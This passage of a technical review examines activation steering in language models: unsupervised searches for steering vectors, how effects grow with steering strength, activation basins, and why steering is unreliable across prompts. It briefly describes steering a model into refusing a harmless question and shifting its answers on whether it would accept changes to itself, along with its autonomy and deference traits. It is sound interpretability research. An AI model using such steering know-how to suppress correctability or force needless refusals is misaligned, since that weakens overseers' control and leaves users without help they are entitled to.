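| Adding two-digit numbers | 0.0% | +71.2 | +68.8 |
| Three variables | 6.2% | +78.8 | +83.8 |
| Chained operations | 11.2% | +72.6 | +78.8 |
| Easy word problems | 96.0% | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Harder word problems | 79.0% | −11.0 | −25.0 |

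The gains are large on problems that assign values to variables. The unsteered model already multiplied numbers correctly 97.5 per cent of the time when asked directly, so the vectors may mainly help it handle the variable format. On harder word problems, where the model did well without steering, both vectors made it clearly less accurate. Ayyub suspects that the steering strength, tuned for the variable problems, was wrong for the word problems.

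There is also some evidence that the best vector is part of the model's normal computation. Ayyub projected the unsteered model's MLP outputs onto it and found that the projections were 3.7 times as large as those onto random directions for arithmetic, but only 0.6 times as large for word problems without mathematics. The difference between the two kinds of text is more informative than the first ratio, which alone would be weak evidence because the random directions ignore the covariance of the activations. For the vector from layers 9 and 18, the ratios were 2.2 for arithmetic and 5.4 for the non-mathematical problems, so it may represent something closer to answering questions in general.

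*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) gives a partial reason to expect vectors from one prompt's Jacobian to work on other prompts. In Qwen-2.5-3B and two Llama models, the Jacobians of a given layer for different prompts shared some of their main directions and had very similar distributions of singular values. But power steering spans many layers, and small differences between prompts could add up across them.

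### How much the choice of vector matters

All of these headline results come from the best vector among many, but luck alone can't explain the arithmetic gains. If Ayyub had tested one useless vector for each of the 378 pairs on 50 questions, with a 6 per cent chance of success on each question, the highest score would have been about 18 per cent, far below 90.

The methods are hard to compare because each reported result is the best of many candidates. MELBO's 63 per cent comes from the best of 32 vectors for one pair of layers, while power steering's 90 per cent is the best result from 378 pairs, in a different model. The higher figure therefore does not show that power steering works better. The share of useful vectors would be a better measure of a search's quality, and for MELBO that share was seven in 32.

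*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* points out that a search without supervision can turn up unexpected behaviour but may also miss the behaviour one wants, so the list may not contain it.

Ayyub compared the methods more directly on Qwen3-14B, using two-choice questions about whether the model would accept changes to itself. MELBO and power steering each produced 12 vectors from the same prompt and the same pair of layers, while contrastive activation addition (CAA) used a single contrastive direction from 150 prompts. MELBO and power steering performed about equally well, and both shifted the answers more than CAA did. But Ayyub chose one of the 12 vectors from each method partly by its effect on the evaluation questions, which gave both methods an advantage over CAA. At high strengths, MELBO and power steering also increasingly kept the model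 from answering clearly, which CAA never did.

*Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, a conference paper by Ayyub and Strand from later in 2026, extended the comparison to seven evaluations. Power steering performed similarly to MELBO when they measured first-token logits, but MELBO did slightly better when the model wrote full answers.

### Can a purely local search work?

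These results conflict with an earlier one. In the discussion of the MELBO post, a reader asked whether the first singular vector of the Jacobian would work as well as optimization. Mack hadn't tried that, but had looked at the first few eigenvectors of the objective's second derivative at θ = 0, using one prompt on Qwen-1.8B. These vectors had no interesting effect at any length, and Mack concluded that full optimization was necessary.

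The two searches should find the same directions. Mack used p = 2 and q = 1, for which the second derivative at zero is 2JᵀJ, where J combines the Jacobians at all token positions. Power steering multiplies v by the same JᵀJ. The only possible mismatch is what they measure at the later layer. Ayyub describes the map as running between MLP outputs, whereas MELBO compares the later layer's activations. If Ayyub's target leaves out the rest of the residual stream, it also leaves out the copy of the perturbation that the stream carries forward, which could change the ranking of directions.

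A more likely explanation is that Mack tried too few vectors, since he looked at only the first few for one prompt. In Ayyub's comparison on Qwen3-14B, the chosen power steering vector was number 9. The best arithmetic vector ranked second for its pair of layers, and Ayyub used a top-ranked vector from the same source layer as an example of a bad vector. Across the model map for Qwen3-8B, lower-ranked singular vectors sometimes changed the output more than higher-ranked ones. Someone who checked only the top few at one pair of layers could easily have missed all the useful vectors.

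The models differ too, and the newer ones may be easier to steer. The prompt is a less likely cause, because Mack's prompt made the model choose between two clear responses, and Ayyub found power steering most effective on such prompts. Mack's later experiments also narrow the disagreement. In them, the linear version of deep causal transcoding, which takes its vectors from the Jacobian, steered Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, though less well than the versions that use more than the first derivative.

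So the Jacobian seems to be good for finding candidates but poor for ranking them. This is expected on a plateau, where slopes are small but often still larger in the directions where the plateau ends soonest. Power steering isn't purely local in practice either, because Ayyub runs the model with a full-sized push along each candidate and keeps those that change the output. This can correct a bad ranking, but it can't recover a direction that was never a candidate. Direction B from the opening example would be lost if a dozen directions like A had larger initial slopes. Settling the question would require running MELBO and power steering on Mack's original model and prompt with the same number of candidates.

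### Hundreds of perpendicular vectors with one effect

*I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* (Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, 2024) complicates the idea, suggested by MELBO's principle, that each vector MELBO finds corresponds to something the model uses. The experiment began with a MELBO vector of length 7 that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python code. The next step was to find a perpendicular vector that produced nearly the same activations eight layers later. Each further vector had to be perpendicular to all the previous ones.

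The activations have 2,048 dimensions, so there could be at most 2,048 such vectors. The search produced 1,558 before the results shrank towards zero, and roughly the first 800 made the model write code. About the first 700 gave almost the same next-token probabilities at the end of the prompt as the original vector.

Perpendicular vectors needn't represent separate features. In a plane, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but both contain a step of length 1 to the right. If moving right makes the model write code, both vectors will work, though each is 1.41 times as long as necessary. For 800 perpendicular vectors of equal length to contain the same step, each would have to be at least 28 times as long as that step.

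The new vectors were much longer than the original. When Goldman-Wetzler and Turner shortened some of them to length 7, the model gave its ordinary reply. The original direction is sensitive and the others seem to be less so, even though they all make the model write code when they are long enough. However, the search didn't penalize length, so shorter vectors that work might exist.

The average of the first two code vectors produced code only some of the time, and averages of three or twenty produced none. A single shared direction doesn't explain this, because averaging should have preserved the vectors' effect along that direction, just as the average of (1, 1) and (1, −1) is (1, 0), which keeps the whole step to the right. The results would make sense if the vectors produced code by different routes, because averaging twenty perpendicular vectors leaves only a twentieth of the push along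 each route.

The post considers two explanations but treats neither as fully convincing. A model might store a common property such as code redundantly, so that it can use whichever direction interferes least with everything else. This fits the finding that vectors for two rarer behaviours, answering as an alien species and posing a science problem, had far fewer close equivalents, but hundreds of copies seem excessive. Alternatively, the long vectors might be adversarial, meaning that they push the model into states that no text produces and that happen to result in code. Their length supports this, but an adversarial search should have worked about equally well for every behaviour.

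Mack's experiments with deep causal transcoding suggest that a vector's length doesn't fully determine its effect. Of 512 vectors with the same length, 240 had a similar effect on how the model began its replies. These 240 were somewhat similar in direction (their average cosine similarity, ignoring sign, was 0.36) but were not confined to a few dimensions. Their average, rescaled to the same length, worked better than a typical vector but worse than the best, so they probably had something in common without being noisy copies of one direction. Removing a single direction from the model had much less effect than adding one. Mack interprets this to mean that the model itself relies mainly on one direction, although adding many others can trigger the same response.

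If so, a direction can be sensitive and have a clear, repeatable effect without being the one the model normally uses for that purpose. MELBO directions also did only slightly better than the controls in the superellipse test. A search for large effects can find ways to change a model's behaviour, but showing that a particular vector is a feature requires separate evidence, such as Ayyub's check that the arithmetic direction is already active on arithmetic.

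## What plateaus and sensitive directions mean for steering

Steering replaces an activation h with h + cv, where v is a vector from matched prompts or an unsupervised search and c is the steering strength. If h lies on a plateau, the model's behaviour should hardly change until c is large enough for h + cv to reach the plateau's edge, and then it should change quickly. The strength needed to reach the edge should be lower in a sensitive direction, and it should vary between prompts because each prompt has its own h.

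The text should deteriorate at much higher strengths, with or without plateaus. Suppose v is perpendicular to h and equally long. Then h + cv points 45° away from h at c = 1, 72° at c = 3 and 84° at c = 10. Normalization removes the extra length, so at large c the next block receives mostly v and very little of the prompt. Useful strengths should therefore lie between the edge of the plateau and the point where too little of the prompt remains.

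Perturbation experiments are only a rough guide to where these points lie. They usually change one token's activation near the start of the network and record the response in a single run. Steering often changes the activations at every token position in a middle layer and continues while the model writes. The altered text becomes part of the model's input, so a small change in the first few words can grow. Fewer layers remain after a middle layer than after an early one, which should make the plateau weaker.

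### Published curves of effect against strength

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives the clearest thresholds. The researchers steered along SAE latents and had an automated judge score the replies. Weak steering had hardly any effect, while strong steering produced nonsense or repetition. The scores of first attempts fell into two groups, because most replies either stayed largely on topic or derailed completely. The researchers defined a latent's threshold as the strength at which the average score was 30 out of 100, and it varied so much that they had to search for it separately for each latent. A low score means a bad answer, so this threshold marks the onset of damage rather than of an intended behaviour.

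*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports the intended behaviour and the damage separately. The researchers steered a model towards various personas with coefficients from 1 to 20, and automated evaluators scored each reply for persona expression, coherence and relevance. Persona expression rose, peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then fell. Coherence and relevance dropped sharply as the coefficient grew and approached zero at the top of the range. Only a minority of traits, mostly formatting or style, benefited from stronger steering. The curves show no flat start, but a plateau could have ended below the lowest coefficient tested.

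*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes three patterns of response to steering strength across five traits in a single model. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew steadily with strength until the output suddenly collapsed. For eagerness to use tools, intermediate strengths made performance worse, while higher strengths first caused formatting errors and then produced a new, stable pattern of behaviour. This is roughly what one would expect if steering moved activations from one plateau to another. For persistence and risk calibration, steering only suppressed the model's usual tendency to ask the user, without producing a new behaviour.

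The same paper argues that coherence depends on the direction of a push as well as its size. Its evidence is that the autonomy vector, with a length of 10.6, still worked at a multiplier of 3, while the deference vector, with a length of 28.5, caused a collapse at the same multiplier. But the resulting pushes were about 32 and 86 long, so size alone could explain the difference.

Raw coefficients are even harder to compare between models. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), vectors for critical personas made models less sycophantic, or less inclined to agree with whatever the user believes. On a Gemma model, their effect was distinct from that of ten random vectors once the coefficient reached 1,000, and most distinct at 2,000. On a Qwen model, the curves were steeper, and some conditions already produced degraded output at 500. The plotted curves leave out the degraded cases, so they understate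 how much strong steering damages the output.

### An S-shaped curve without a plateau

The softmax, which also prolongs the flat part of a KL curve, can make a token's probability start flat, rise steeply and level off as steering strength increases, just as a plateau boundary would. Suppose two tokens compete, and each unit of strength raises the target token's logit by 1 relative to the other's. If the target's probability is 1 per cent without steering, it is 7 per cent at a strength of 2, 36 per cent at 4, 80 per cent at 6 and 97 per cent at 8.

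Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive such a curve for a simplified language model in which a linear map turns each text's embedding directly into logits, so there are no intermediate layers that could form a plateau. They assume the model has learned its training data perfectly, and they steer it with a contrastive direction. The combined probability of all the target concept's tokens then follows an S-shaped curve.

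As steering strength increases, the probability of most individual tokens rises to a peak and then falls, because the few tokens that the steering vector boosts most eventually dominate the distribution. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than those inside it. This leaves a range of strengths in which the concept is prominent but the model's wording can still vary.

The theory also gives the damage to the model's predictions on ordinary text. Near zero strength, the increase in the average loss is approximately

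ΔL ≈ ½ V c²

Here V measures how unevenly the steering vector affects the tokens that the model considers likely. The increase in loss has no term proportional to c, because a perfectly trained model is at a minimum of the loss. So weak steering raises the loss very little, but there is no threshold below which it has no effect. For a real transformer, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits depend only on the normalized steering vector once the strength is extremely high. The output then no longer responds to the prompt, so the loss stops rising.

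Tests of these predictions covered eleven models, the largest with several billion parameters, and twelve concepts such as joy, evil and mathematics. At each steering strength, the steered model wrote 32 completions of each of 12 prompts, and another model judged whether the concept was present. The share of completions containing the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve as strength increased. In some exceptions, punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated. On a million tokens of web text, the loss formed a U around zero strength and levelled off at the extremes, as predicted.

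An S-shaped curve for a probability or for a judge's yes-or-no verdict is therefore poor evidence of a plateau. A logit difference or a late-layer L2 distance that stays flat and then jumps on a single prompt would be better evidence.

### Effects that grow in proportion to strength

Some curves have no flat part. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steers models towards moral concerns such as care and fairness. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a straight line explained more than 97 per cent of the variation in the average effect (R² > 0.97) for care, fairness and sanctity. All five concerns tested had an R² of at least 0.90, so the researchers summarize each curve by its slope. The power steering experiments on Qwen3-14B also produced mostly linear changes at strengths from −25 to 25. That result is weaker evidence of linearity than it appears, because the experimenter had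 selected the vectors partly for how linearly the logits responded to them.

Researchers now commonly measure steering by a slope. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), for example, defines steerability as the slope of a straight line fitted to the average logit difference at several steering strengths. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) fits curves to its own data and rejects the hypothesis that the effect is proportional to steering strength. It also warns that a ratio of slopes depends on the strengths tested and becomes unreliable when the effect approaches a ceiling.

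Average behaviour across prompts can change linearly with steering strength even when each prompt changes abruptly. The table illustrates this with ten hypothetical prompts, each of which switches completely from one behaviour to another at its own threshold. In the second column, the thresholds are evenly spaced from 0.5 to 9.5 in steps of 1. In the third, they cluster around the middle, at 2.5, 3.5, 3.5, 4.5, 4.5, 5.5, 5.5, 6.5, 6.5 and 7.5. The last column shows a single prompt with a threshold of 5.5. The bottom row gives the R² of a straight line fitted to the values at every whole-number strength from 0 to 10.

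| Strength | Switched, evenly spaced thresholds | Switched, clustered thresholds | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 6 | 60% | 70% | 100% |
| 8 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| R² | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

With evenly spaced thresholds, the average is a perfect straight line even though no prompt changes gradually. With clustered thresholds, the average is flat at each end but would still pass an R² ≥ 0.90 requirement. Even the single step has an R² of 0.75. So we can infer little about how individual prompts respond from a high R² for an average.

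This is only a possible reconciliation, and none of these studies tests it. The two groups of scores in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* fit it, but they could also arise because one badly chosen word can derail a whole reply. Individual curves may also be close to linear. Steering at a middle layer leaves fewer layers in which a plateau can form, and a contrastive direction may leave the plateau at such a low strength that all the tested strengths lie beyond it. Plotting the logit difference separately for each prompt, with several strengths close to zero, would distinguish between these explanations.

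### How large an effective push is

Effective steering vectors move the activation a substantial distance. The examples from Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotate the activation at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B by 20° and 30°, which moves it by 35 and 52 per cent of its length. After a 20° rotation towards the female end of a gender direction, the model continued "The other day I met someone who" by mentioning a woman's earrings. After a 30° rotation towards an equal mixture of the female and poverty directions, it described a homeless woman.

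In the mixture, each direction receives only 1/√2 of the push, about as much as a 21° rotation towards that direction alone would give it. Both concepts still appeared in the text. These are single sample completions, so they show that such a push can work but not how often.

The power steering experiments used steering vectors of a similar size. After trying a fixed strength, the experimenter set each vector to 0.35 times the length of the residual stream. Adding a perpendicular vector of that length turns an activation by 19° and makes it 6 per cent longer, so the change is almost the same as a 20° rotation.

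Near the start of GPT-2 small, a displacement of 35 per cent would cover about half the typical distance between two unrelated activations. It is small only compared with the random perturbation needed for the same effect. Random rotations in that model had little effect below about 40°, a displacement of 68 per cent. In Gemma-2-9B, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that some of their directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as others, measured by KL divergence, so a displacement of 35 per cent may be far too much for one vector and have no visible effect for another.

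### Steering from one basin to another

Finlayson and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether plateaus explain steering. They describe steering as moving an activation from one low-speed basin into a neighbouring one. If they are right, a steering vector can fail by being too long as well as too short, because it can carry the activation past the intended basin.

They began with refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They computed a contrastive direction from harmful and harmless requests, then mapped the speed around the activations of the model's replies. Many of these maps showed two basins along the refusal direction, one containing activations from refusals and the other containing activations from ordinary answers.

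Finlayson and colleagues then asked the model why the sky is blue and steered only the first token of its reply into the refusal basin. The model refused to answer, and the activations of the following, unsteered tokens also tended to lie in the refusal basin. This single push had to be relatively strong, whereas researchers usually apply a weaker push at every position. The example illustrates how steering one token into a basin can determine the rest of a reply, but the evidence comes from very few prompts.

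In their larger experiment, Finlayson and colleagues switched Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. The steering vector was the difference between the average layer-16 activations on English and Chinese Wikipedia articles. When they moved activations along this direction, the next token was English in the first basin and Chinese in the second. They therefore set the steering strength separately for each activation, pushing it exactly to the point of lowest speed in the neighbouring basin.

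They compared the rule with the original length of the vector, with the single length that worked best on 1,000 tuning examples, and with an oracle that picked the best strength for each test example after seeing the results. Each test set contained 10,000 tokens of English text. The table shows how often the most likely next token was Chinese and how often it was clearly not Chinese. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language.

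| Strength | Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other web text | Not Chinese, other web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original length | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Set by the basin | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Oracle | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

Setting the strength by the basin worked better than any fixed strength on both kinds of text, and the differences were statistically significant. The rule doesn't use the output tokens, so this is evidence that the speed profile contains information about how strongly to steer. But the gain was modest, as the rule removed only about 9 per cent of the gap in non-Chinese tokens between the tuned strength and the oracle on Wikipedia, and about 37 per cent on other web text.

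Some of the gain may also be unrelated to basins. The rule adapts the strength to each activation, and the table contains no simpler method that does so, such as rotating every activation by the same angle. The rule also applies no steering when the only other basin lies in the opposite direction, which often happens when the output is already Chinese. The test checks only the script of one token, so a model that produced meaningless Chinese characters would score as well as one that continued the text sensibly.

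### Why a vector fails on some prompts

Steering vectors that work on average often fail on individual prompts. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. They added contrastive vectors at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older open model. For each dataset, they built vectors from 250 examples, tested them on 500 others, and recorded how much steering raised the logit of the desired answer relative to that of the other answer.

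The average effect was positive, but steering moved the logits the wrong way for about a third of the test questions. This share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets. Vectors from seven types of training prompt had similar effects on average, even though some pairs of vectors for the same behaviour had a cosine similarity of only 0.07.

Steering worked better on datasets where the differences between matched examples' training activations pointed in similar directions. It also worked better where the training activations of positive and negative examples formed well-separated groups along the steering vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on the same model and datasets, concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

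Plateaus could add to this explanation but can't replace it. Steering should have almost no effect on a prompt whose activation stays on its plateau, and there is no obvious reason for it to have a strong effect in the wrong direction. The measure used by Braun and colleagues doesn't distinguish weak effects from strong ones, because it counts any negative change, however small. Suppose that 60 per cent of prompts leave their plateau and shift clearly towards the desired answer, while the other 40 per cent shift by tiny amounts, about half of them in each direction. About 20 per cent of prompts would then count as moving the wrong way, although steering had hardly changed the model's answers to them.

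Neither the paper nor the thesis measures how far a prompt's activation is from a plateau boundary. Most of the paper's experiments use only one strength, so they can't show whether a higher strength would have worked on the prompts where steering failed. A straightforward test would be to find the plateau-breaking angle along the steering vector for each question and check whether it predicts the effect better than the two properties of the training activations do. The experiment on Chinese text comes closest to this test, since it sets the strength by each activation's surroundings, but its reported results don't show whether distance to the boundary explains the failures.

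There is also evidence that high sensitivity can be harmful. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) measures how strongly the loss for a desired behaviour curves when the steering vector changes slightly. It tests four behaviours in 36 conditions across Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Steering only along the directions of highest curvature reversed the intended behaviour in every condition, on 53 to 100 per cent of inputs.

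These sharp directions make up only 1 to 5 per cent of an ordinary contrastive vector's squared length. Removing them hardly changes the vector (its cosine similarity with the original stays above 0.974) but typically reduces the curvature along it fourfold. The reversals may occur because a loss with strong upward curvature rises both when such a direction is added and when it is subtracted, so either change does harm. This curvature describes the effect of small changes to the vector, not the distance to a plateau's edge. Still, choosing steering vectors by sensitivity alone is risky, because a direction can have a large effect on the output without having the intended effect.

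### Steering in larger models

A 2026 paper in *Science* reports that newer and larger models were more steerable, even though plateau boundaries become sharper as models grow, which might be expected to make larger models harder to steer.

These findings are compatible, because a sharper boundary isn't necessarily farther away. Suppose a boundary lies halfway between two activations. In a small model it takes up 20 per cent of the path, so the change begins 0.40 of the way along and ends at 0.60. In a larger model it takes up only 5 per cent, so the change begins at 0.475 and ends at 0.525. A steering vector has to move the larger model's activation farther before its output starts to change, but less far to complete the switch. If steerability means how reliably a strong enough vector produces the target behaviour, the larger model could easily score higher. The interpolation experiments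 measure how abruptly the output changes along a path between two prompts, but not how far a steering vector has to move the activation to change it.

However, not every steering method works reliably on large models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three established methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many models showed no improvement, and some became worse. One of the methods, which adds the average outputs of selected attention heads to the residual stream, was unreliable even on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

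Another method, DoLa, compares the predictions of the last layer with those of an earlier one to make answers more truthful. It raised accuracy on a set of misleading questions from 26 to 32 per cent in the original Llama 7B but lowered it from 44 to 39 per cent in Qwen 2 72B. DoLa doesn't move activations, so its failures have little bearing on plateaus, but they do show that whether one model is "more steerable" than another depends on the method as well as the models.

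### Choosing and comparing strengths

The outcome of comparing two interventions can depend on what is held equal. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, using grammatical choices such as "is" or "are". They transferred the values of a fixed group of SAE latents from a plural sentence to a singular one, or the reverse, to see whether the model's preferred verb changed. Different ways of calculating the values of the same latents produce slightly different interventions.

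Zhang and colleagues used the SAE's own encoder for the reference push and a least-squares fit for the alternative. They rescaled the alternative to match the reference in either total length or KL divergence from the unperturbed output. On 304 new inputs to Llama-3.1-8B, the reference push changed the preferred verb 175 times. The alternative missed 11 of these changes and added one elsewhere when matched on length, but agreed with the reference every time when matched on KL divergence. The average difference in effect was 0.181 logits with equal length and 0.021 with equal KL divergence.

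Equal KL divergence wasn't always the better control. On 24 inputs that tested "himself" against "herself" in Gemma-2-2B, matching the length separately at each token position gave the best agreement. Matching KL divergence also requires the model's output on the input being tested, so Zhang and colleagues recommend it for diagnosis. For steering, this means that a small advantage of one vector over another may disappear if equal strength is defined differently. It is safer to claim that one vector is better if the advantage holds at both equal length and equal KL divergence.

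Researchers also need to search for a suitable strength separately at each layer. In the power steering experiments on Qwen3-8B, MLP outputs had lengths of 5 to 15 in early layers and 100 to 700 in late ones, so a fixed strength of 10 made the text incoherent when applied early and had little effect when applied late. Scaling each vector by the length of the residual stream largely solved both problems. Reporting the strength as a share of that length or as an angle, rather than as a bare coefficient such as 200 or 2,000, also lets others compare results between layers and models.

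If a steering vector doesn't work at a layer, scaling it up won't make it work. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that for some concepts steering had an effect only at late layers, such as layer 22 in a Gemma model and layer 13 in an OLMo model. At earlier layers the concept was present in the activations, but adding its direction had no effect. Someone who tested a single early layer might mistake this lack of effect for a very wide plateau.

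Steering experiments should test both signs of a vector. An unsupervised search doesn't identify which sign produces the interesting behaviour, and many power steering vectors changed the output under only one sign. The search tried just one sign of each vector, so it may have missed some useful ones. The intended sign of a contrastive vector is known, but steering with the opposite sign is still a useful control. Reversing a vector that represents the concept should reduce the behaviour or leave it unchanged, so if both signs produce the same change, general disruption is the more likely cause.

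Another check is to compare the steering vector with random vectors that have the covariance of real activations. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, the effect of these random vectors changed with the coefficient, so the control has to cover the same range of coefficients as the steering vector. A control at a single coefficient could make the steering vector look better or worse than it is.

Finally, text quality should be measured on the same outputs as the target behaviour. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the steering strength at which the model clearly degenerates, then searching lower strengths for the one that expresses the concept most while keeping the loss within a set limit. An average loss can hide a few ruined replies among many good ones, especially if prompts have different thresholds. It therefore helps to report the share of replies that broke down at each strength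 and to keep those replies in the results.
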